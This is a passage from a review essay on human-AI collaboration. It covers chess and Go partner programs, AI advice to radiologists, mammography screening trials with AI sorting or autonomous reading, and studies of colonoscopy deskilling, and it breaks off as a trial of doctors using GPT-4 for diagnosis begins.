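Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that Maia predicts the human move more than half of the time, although an average turn in chess offers over 30 legal moves. They also checked it for some known human habits. Maia captured, gave check and castled more often than Leela did, as people tend to, but it did not avoid backward moves as people do. Maia is a reasonable stand-in for the moves a person makes, but not for a person who reads advice, doubts it and asks for a reason.

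### Partners for a weak player

Hamade and colleagues wanted a strong program whose position a much weaker player could take over at any moment. They tested candidates in two team games, with Maia 1100 as the weak partner on both sides.

In the *tag team* game, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the two cannot consult. In *hand and brain*, which people also play for fun, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a move he knows is not the best, because it suits his partner better.

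The opposing team always had Leela as its strong partner. Against it, Hamade and colleagues tried three kinds of program:

- The *tree* agent is Maia with a search added. It looks ahead using Maia's own predictions and contains no strong engine at all.
- The *expector* considers who might make the next two moves, one for each team. There are four combinations of strong and weak players, and it picks the move with the best average chance of winning across them. As a brain, it averages over the moves its hand would probably make with each type of piece.
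- The *attuned* agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The scores below count a draw as half a win, so two equal teams would each get 50 per cent.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
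| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag team version), 4.5% (hand and brain version) |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three did better than Leela as partners for a weak player, but lost badly to it when they played alone. Maia, in the last row, was the closest to the weak player's level and by far the worst partner, so similarity in level can't explain why the three were better partners than Leela.

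To see where the wins came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. In the expector's tag team games, the expector played slightly worse moves than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with Leela's 1.16. But the Maia on the expector's team lost only 3.37 points per move, while the identical Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. By giving up 0.21 points on its own moves, the expector gained 0.84 on its partner's. Suppose an attacking move wins only if the next move is exactly right, while a quieter move leaves three good ways to continue. The quieter move is often better if a weak player has an even chance of moving next.

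The expector gained part of this advantage by setting problems for the weak player on the other team, rather than by helping its partner. A version that Hamade and colleagues built only to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5 per cent, and one built only to help its own Maia scored 57. In hand and brain, the tree agent won most often even though its choices led its own hand to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have played unprompted. The other team's mistakes more than made up for this. A radiologist has no opponent to confuse, so 57 per cent is a better guide than 66.5 to what such a design might offer outside games.

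These experiments also don't show that a strong machine should have a weak partner. The rules required one, and Leela would surely have beaten any of these teams easily if it had played every move itself. The results do show that some kinds of help add little. Maia playing alone scored 40 per cent against a hand and brain team of Leela and Maia, so having a superhuman engine name the piece raised Maia's strength by only about 70 rating points, although Leela is well over a thousand points stronger than Maia.

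A partner program also needs an accurate model of how a person plays, as well as of their strength. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, using only the generic Maia nearest to each player's rating to predict their moves. The expector's median score fell to 53.3 per cent, but it was still clearly ahead in 18 of the 23 cases. When they replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, the expector lost, scoring 44 per cent.

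### Deciding whose move to trust

In the tag team, a coin flip determines when the weak partner moves. A freestyle player had to decide at every turn whether to trust the engine, and Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this decision. In their simulation, Maia 1900 and a Leela network, both without search, each propose a move in a game against Stockfish. If they agree, the team plays that move; otherwise, a *manager* chooses between the two proposals.

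In the most even team, Maia alone scored 0.40 over 1,000 games and Leela alone scored 0.35, again counting draws as half. A manager therefore achieves synergy if the team scores above 0.40. With a manager that chose at random, the team scored between 0.35 and 0.40.

Shoresh and Loewenstein next tried an expert manager, a stronger Stockfish that scored both proposals and picked the better one. The team scored 0.48 when this expert searched one move deep and no more than 0.50 when it searched deeper, although the expert at its deepest setting would have scored 0.94 playing alone. This is probably because the expert rates each proposal as if it were going to play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela will. Hamade and colleagues set out to fix this mismatch.

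The team did better, scoring 0.54, with a manager that had no expert knowledge. This manager was a network that learned from the team's disagreements. The researchers played each game on from both proposed moves and gave the network the results. The network saw only the position, not the two moves, and nobody taught it the rules of chess.

In theory, the team could have scored much higher. An "oracle" manager played out both proposals against an exact copy of the opponent, then chose the one that led to the better result. Its team scored 0.80. By this measure, the trained manager achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

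However, the oracle knows how the opponent will reply, which no judge of human and machine strengths could know. Suppose two equally good players each win 40 per cent of their games, with no draws and independent results. Someone who could see both results in advance and pick the better one would win 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) from a single choice, even if neither player understood anything the other did not. Some of the 0.80 must come from this kind of foresight, so the figure exaggerates what a better manager could achieve.

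The synergy these teams achieved also shrank as Leela got stronger. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same, brought in three successively better Leela networks, and strengthened the opponent to match. In the least lopsided team, the trained manager still narrowly improved on Leela alone, and the expert did somewhat better. In the other two, neither manager improved on Leela. The oracle still improved on Leela substantially, though it chose Maia's moves only sparingly. Maia helped through a few decisive moves, much like the bishop move that Edwards found against Lobanov, and neither manager could identify them. A modern engine using its full search would make the team even more lopsided.

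In 1982 Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko found that the chess programs of their day were better at tactics, while humans were better at positional questions, especially pawn structure. This gave a rule of thumb for when to trust each. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a similar rule in their trained manager's choices, comparing features such as pawn structure, the number of available moves and the king's freedom. No single feature made much difference. When they trained a simple weighted sum of the features to do the manager's job, it chose the same player every time. The manager had learned something real about when to trust Maia, but it was too complicated to state as a rule of thumb.

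No live person took part in any of these teams. The results could understate what people contribute, since a centaur player can question the engine, explore a line and suggest a new idea, while Maia can only propose its first choice. They could also overstate it, because a real player may stick with a bad idea after the engine has refuted it.

### Tests with live players

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested the idea behind the expector on people. Let V(s) be the score a particular kind of player can expect from position s, and let Q(s, a) be the score they can expect if the machine plays move a there and leaves the rest to them. The benefit of stepping in is then

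Q(s, a) − V(s)

A machine that may step in once per game should pick the position and move that make this difference largest. Stockfish also chooses the move with the best expected result, but its estimate assumes near-perfect play afterwards. To estimate how people would play instead, Narayanan and colleagues trained a Maia-style network on 256 million positions, with the player's rating as one of its inputs.

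In simulations, a single move chosen this way was worth more than Stockfish's move at every level. The advantage was just over two percentage points for players rated 800 and only about 0.3 for players rated 2400, who can follow up an engine's move much better. The advantage shrank as the machine made more of the moves, because it then had less need to allow for the person. At 800, moves chosen this way were still better when the machine made half the moves, but at 2400, Stockfish's moves were better once the machine made more than about one move in 20.

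For the live test, 20 players from local chess clubs played 30 games each. Every game began just after a move had been made for the player. A third of these moves were human moves, a third were Stockfish's choices, and a third were the choices tailored to players of the player's rating. The player then continued alone, at blitz speed, against a human-like program of about the same level.

Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the tailored move than after either of the others. In the lowest-rated group, the tailored move's advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. There was no difference above 2000. This surprised the researchers, because their model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every level. The model seems to have underestimated how well strong players handle the positions Stockfish rates highly.

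These effects are huge for one move, largely because of the choice of positions. Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where they expected a large gap, since detecting the small gap in ordinary positions could have taken tens of thousands of games. The players also received no advice. They started after the move, so they could not reject it or ask what it was for. Still, the results are direct evidence from real people that a move an engine rates as inferior can be more helpful. This evidence concerns the gain over the person alone. The study did not test for synergy, and there could hardly have been any, because Stockfish playing the whole game would have beaten these opponents almost every time.

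In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 club players play hand and brain with a Maia rated 1500. Before each turn, the player chose which of the two roles to take. Over more than 1,100 such decisions, players mostly kept the role they had, and the quality of play tended to be lower after a switch. Switching may not have caused the lower quality, since people may switch when a position becomes difficult.

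The interviews are more useful for judging support. Players make half of the decision in either role, yet many felt that naming the piece gave them more control than choosing the move. Their preferences also depended on how good they thought Maia was, which half of the decision looked harder, and how much they wanted to influence the direction of the game. A designer who fixes the division of labour in advance will choose one that doesn't suit some people. Nargund and colleagues did not compare Maia with other partners, so their study cannot show whether a human-like partner is easier to work with than a stronger one.

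### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A well-designed partner helps a person during a game but may not make them a better player afterward. The best-known experiment on lasting improvement used AlphaZero, which was not designed to partner with people. It learned chess without human games and gives no reasons for its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

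They searched for the ideas in three stages.

1. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line it considered worse. At each step of both lines they recorded the activity in one layer of the network as a list of numbers, z⁺ for the good line and z⁻ for the bad one. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) Such a v is a candidate concept, a quantity that stays higher throughout the good plan than throughout the bad one.
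2. They checked that another program could learn it. As the student they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. They checked that it was new, by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce v more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

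The researchers found positions that fitted each concept and used them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes a pawn into attacking it, and then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still at home.

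All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. They first attempted a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7 out of 12, and a third from 3 to 5 out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Altogether they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

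That players of this standard improved after studying a few dozen examples is remarkable, but the experiment had no control group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have taught the grandmasters to expect strange moves, which would raise their scores even if they had not grasped the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely in players so used to looking for unusual ideas. They did run a suitable comparison for their machine student, and a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than one trained on examples of the concept. They could have run the same comparison on people by having a few grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. The study also counted a puzzle as solved only if the answer matched AlphaZero's, and it did not examine the grandmasters' own games afterwards.

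### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger but less controlled test. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong Go programs became publicly available the following year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after KataGo's choice.

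The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The two trends are connected, though less simply than the paper's title suggests. Before the programs arrived, moves that took a game into new territory scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left new moves only 0.09 points worse. Novelty cannot explain the improvement in the other moves.

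*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a Go program, which suggests copying. Shin and colleagues tested whether players had learned or only memorised moves. They found that quality also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game contains, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would be no use. Players could still have copied a program's general habits without matching its exact moves, but applying a habit successfully in a new position is most of what people mean by learning.

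A change over time could have other causes, such as better coaching. The strongest evidence against such explanations is a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

In another study that the review describes, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with younger players gaining considerably more. Professionals therefore seem to have gained much more from having a program of their own than from almost a year of studying AlphaGo's published games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*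 (2020) offers a reason, finding that people seem to make better decisions when they can observe the AI's reasoning process. AlphaGo was closed, but with a program on their own computer, players could explore positions between games. They could try the move they would have made, see the reply and watch the estimated chance of winning fall.

### Chess computers as sparring partners

Earlier chess players improved with machines that offered far less insight. The first commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, and most people used them as opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka, in *Training with AI*, followed more than 50,000 players through 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Players in the Soviet Union could not get the machines until after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989, which created two natural experiments. Western players pulled ahead after 1977, and players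 in the Soviet Union and its successor states caught up after 1989, as expected if the machines helped players improve.

Many other things changed in 1989, so the details matter more than the overall trend. Early chess computers had a limitation that made them better opponents for someone playing White, and the players' results improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the machines of the time benefited. The benefit was larger for those who had few chess events nearby, and so few human opponents to practise against. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce all three patterns.

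People who had access to chess computers became worse at punishing an opponent's blunders. Human training partners get tired and leave pieces undefended. Computers don't get tired, so people who trained with them had less practice at noticing such mistakes. Maia makes human-like errors and might be better for this kind of practice, but Gaessler and Piezunka's data can't test this because they end 20 years before Maia appeared.

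People can therefore improve by learning from an autonomous player, even if nobody designed it to teach. The evidence for this is better in Go and in the history of chess computers than in the experiment with grandmasters, which has attracted more attention because of its ingenious method. The machine needs to be stronger than the learner, but apparently it can be stronger by any margin. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, when no human has exceeded 3,900, and people have still learned from programs of this kind. They need to be able to play against the machine or question it for as long as they like.

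Chess and Go players who learn from engines have to make their own decisions afterwards, because tournament rules forbid consulting an engine during a game. They therefore have good reason to remember what they learned. The worry about deskilling arises in work such as endoscopy and programming, where people usually have the AI running while they work.

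## Reading medical scans with AI

The AI that radiologists work with is usually an image classifier, a program that takes in a scan and returns a number, such as the chance that a shadow is cancer. A hospital can use the same classifier in three ways. It can show the number to a radiologist as advice, use it to sort the scans and decide how many people read each one, or let the classifier report some results alone.

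### Advice to radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

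The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its input did not include the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), so the radiologists sometimes had information that it lacked. For example, an opaque patch on a lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which raises the chance of cancer.

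Radiologists are expensive and differ widely in skill, so the researchers compared each one with themselves, in three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

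Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. The specialists saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. The scores therefore measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. The main results cover two broad findings: opaque patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

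The study compared the AI with the radiologists using AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with an unaided radiologist's estimate scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

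On average, the radiologists who saw the AI's predictions got none of this benefit. The gap between their estimates and the predictions shrank by 18 per cent, so they did not ignore the AI, but their accuracy did not improve significantly and they took about 4 per cent longer. Clinical history did reduce the average distance between their estimates and the experts' verdict, by 4 per cent. In terms of the three baselines, B was about the same as P, although M was higher than P for most radiologists, so there was neither synergy nor a gain over the person alone.

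### How the radiologists misused the advice

The average combines large effects in both directions. Advice improved radiologists' assessments when the AI predicted that a condition was almost certainly absent, and worsened them when its prediction was in the middle range. It helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

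Extra information should not make a careful reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been misusing it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. Underweighting the AI's evidence loses some of its benefit, but it cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

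The harm came from correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50 per cent, and the AI's prediction is 30 per cent. Since 30 is twice the usual rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate above 50. But the AI's prediction is a lower estimate based on the same shadow, so the radiologist should probably lower theirs. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

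In about 22 per cent of readings, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI's advice increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52 per cent, treating it as independent pointed the right way but too strongly, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25 per cent, it pointed the right way without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. Weighted by how often they occurred, these three effects nearly cancel.

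Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly less accurate AI could be a better partner if its developers trained it on information that the radiologist does not already have. Similarly, the chess programs that made the best partners for a weak player were weaker than Leela when they played alone.

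### Giving each case to a person or a machine

If radiologists misuse AI advice, a hospital might do better to withhold it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case once the AI has made its prediction: the AI, a radiologist who has not seen the prediction, or a radiologist who has. At each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated how often each option led to errors. They counted a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which is what the radiologists' own decisions implied, and added $10 for a radiologist's time. They then assigned the case to the option with the lowest total cost.

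Whether AI should read scans alone depends on what a missed diagnosis costs. For opaque patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs so much that the $10 for a radiologist's reading hardly matters, radiologists should still decide only 51 per cent of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases this way leads to fewer errors than leaving them all to unaided radiologists, and saves $4.90 a case.

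When the AI is confident that the condition is absent, it is more accurate alone than a radiologist with its help, and the radiologist works no faster. When the AI is unsure, a radiologist alone is more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction makes the radiologist less accurate. An ideal reasoner would use the AI's prediction in a large share of the harder cases, so the recommendation against combining radiologists with AI holds only as long as radiologists keep misusing its predictions.

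It also considers one condition at a time. A radiologist who has to look at an X-ray for a possible tumour saves little if the AI has already ruled out an enlarged heart, so the savings would be smaller for patients who might have several conditions. Radiologists might also read differently once they knew the AI was handling the easy cases.

The participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output, but they did not have years of experience working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

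This could mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they stopped checking it. Agreement does not show who was right, and patients' unchanged mortality fits either explanation. Gérard Cachon, a Wharton professor who took part in the same discussion as Moehring, gives a reason to worry about the second. He points out that inspecting an AI's work becomes less rewarding as the AI improves, because a careful check rarely finds a mistake, so an employer has to pay more to get equally careful checking.

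### The MASAI trial

Breast screening allows a stronger test than chest X-rays, because many of the cancers that readers miss come to light later. AI could also save a lot of routine work, since European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram and about 97 per cent are normal. Britain is 30 per cent short of clinical radiologists, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, and forecasters expect the shortfall to reach 40 per cent by 2028.

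*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. The trial assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to standard screening or screening with AI, and excluded 19 from the analysis (HealthDay, 2026). In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and the AI's risk score determined whether a second did too. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine (Lund University).

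The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. In earlier analyses, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), screening with the AI detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work. The doctors' reference service epocrates reports sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening detected) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it cleared).

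| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI sorting and marking |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 5.0 | about 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | standard | 44% less |

The approximate figures follow from the others by arithmetic.

The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers that press reports emphasised amounts to roughly 82 cases instead of 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did. Women in the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer of the more aggressive types, but DenseBreast-info, an educational site about breast screening, notes that those differences were not statistically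 significant.

Cancers found at screening rose by about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been found within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those does not help a woman. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many there were of each.

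Even if every extra cancer was worth finding, the gain could not be credited to the AI's advice alone, because the AI also determined how many people read each scan. High-risk scans had two readers, who also saw the AI's marks, and the other scans had one. Radiologists may also have looked harder at a scan because it was assigned for double reading. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed one group in which the AI only sorted the scans and another in which it only marked them. It also had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it could not test for synergy.

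MASAI still seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, since a radiologist with AI support did at least as well as two without it. The AI's sorting may explain the difference, and the kind of advice may matter too. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, so they can examine the spot for themselves, whereas a probability alone gives them nothing to check.

### Reading with no radiologist

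A study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute suggests that AI alone can match the standard of two radiologists in a Swedish screening programme, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in 2023. Most proposals for autonomous reading are more modest. They let AI clear the scans that look plainly normal and leave the rest to people.

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested this arrangement on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, the researchers evaluated every examination under two strategies. The first was ordinary double reading. In the second, no radiologist read the scans that the company's software rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because the same women went through both strategies, differences between patients could not affect the comparison.

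Under the AI strategy, radiologists had 63.6 per cent less reading to do, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. However, the number of women recalled for further tests rose by 14.8 per cent, which exceeded the trial's limit for judging the strategy no worse. The rise was in ordinary digital mammography. In tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image, the recall and detection rates stayed about the same.

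The extra cancers in AITIC must have been found in the scans that radiologists read with AI support, because leaving scans unread cannot raise detection. AITIC therefore mixes sorting with advice, as MASAI does. Letting the AI act alone on the other scans saved the work, and the trial suggests that it did so without an overall loss of detection.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certificate for an AI that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and that at least one radiologist must read every scan the AI does not clear. The certificate allows Vara to offer this mode across Europe, but a screening programme may use it only if national guidelines permit it, and some do not.

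In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. But according to DenseBreast-info, a radiologist has always made the final interpretation of mammograms, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices like Vara's from August 2028.

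PRAIM, the largest study behind Vara's product, covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists used the AI while reading scans and chose which cases to use it on. The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. It did not test what happens when nobody reads the scans that the AI clears.

Vara relies more on its monitoring system, which tracks the equipment, the detection rate and the recall rate at each site, and restores full human reading if any of these moves outside set limits. This monitoring could detect problems such as a new X-ray machine whose images the classifier misreads. A cancer in a scan that nobody read would be harder to detect, because it would be found only when the woman developed symptoms or returned for her next screening.

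Practical problems also hinder automation. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of routine screening in Aberdeen, the AI did not read 1,260 mammograms, about one in ten of those it received, because they met its exclusion criteria. A software fault kept nearly 5,000 others from reaching it. A programme that relies on AI to clear scans needs enough radiologists to read them when the AI cannot.

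The evidence also transfers poorly between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, found an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, but estimated that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Neither the age nor the design of the studies explained the spread. The review concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. That is fair for replacing them altogether, but clearing only the most obviously normal scans is a much easier task, and AITIC is reasonable evidence that it can work.

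### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

Using AI for advice, sorting or autonomous reading may also affect what doctors can do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around possible growths on the live video. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

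Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations without AI. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) of *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

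That is plausible, because in an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them look for growths. But the Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate.

At least one important thing did change when Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come or how long the doctors spent looking.

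With AI, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent without AI in the same months and 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that other trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by measuring P after doctors had got used to it. Here, B − P is a gain of 2.9 percentage points if P comes from after the AI's arrival, but a loss of 3.1 points if P comes from before. However, if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, that would also lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

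The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two thirds of the total fall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they were highest initially, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these adenomas matter more for cancer.

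Two studies in the journal *Endoscopy* found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
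|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their rate was about the same as before, adjusting for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days, so the two results contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Like the Polish study, theirs is weakened by the lack of a group that never used AI. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

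*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers the three years after a single Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, in the same journal, nevertheless welcomed the study as reassuring.

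*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in reply, points out that in the same data doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the patients they examined without AI. They also found more large adenomas in those patients. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that matching missed. But if the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of whether AI helps or deskills doctors, because a doctor can raise it by finding more growths that hardly matter.

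## Doctors and patients using language models for diagnosis

An image classifier gives a radiologist a number to accept or reject, while a language model can read a written description of a patient, suggest diagnoses, give reasons for them and answer questions. The language model is closer to the partner Licklider had in mind, so one might expect doctors to benefit more from it.

An early trial was discouraging. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Just over half were fully qualified, and the rest were still training in their specialty. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4.

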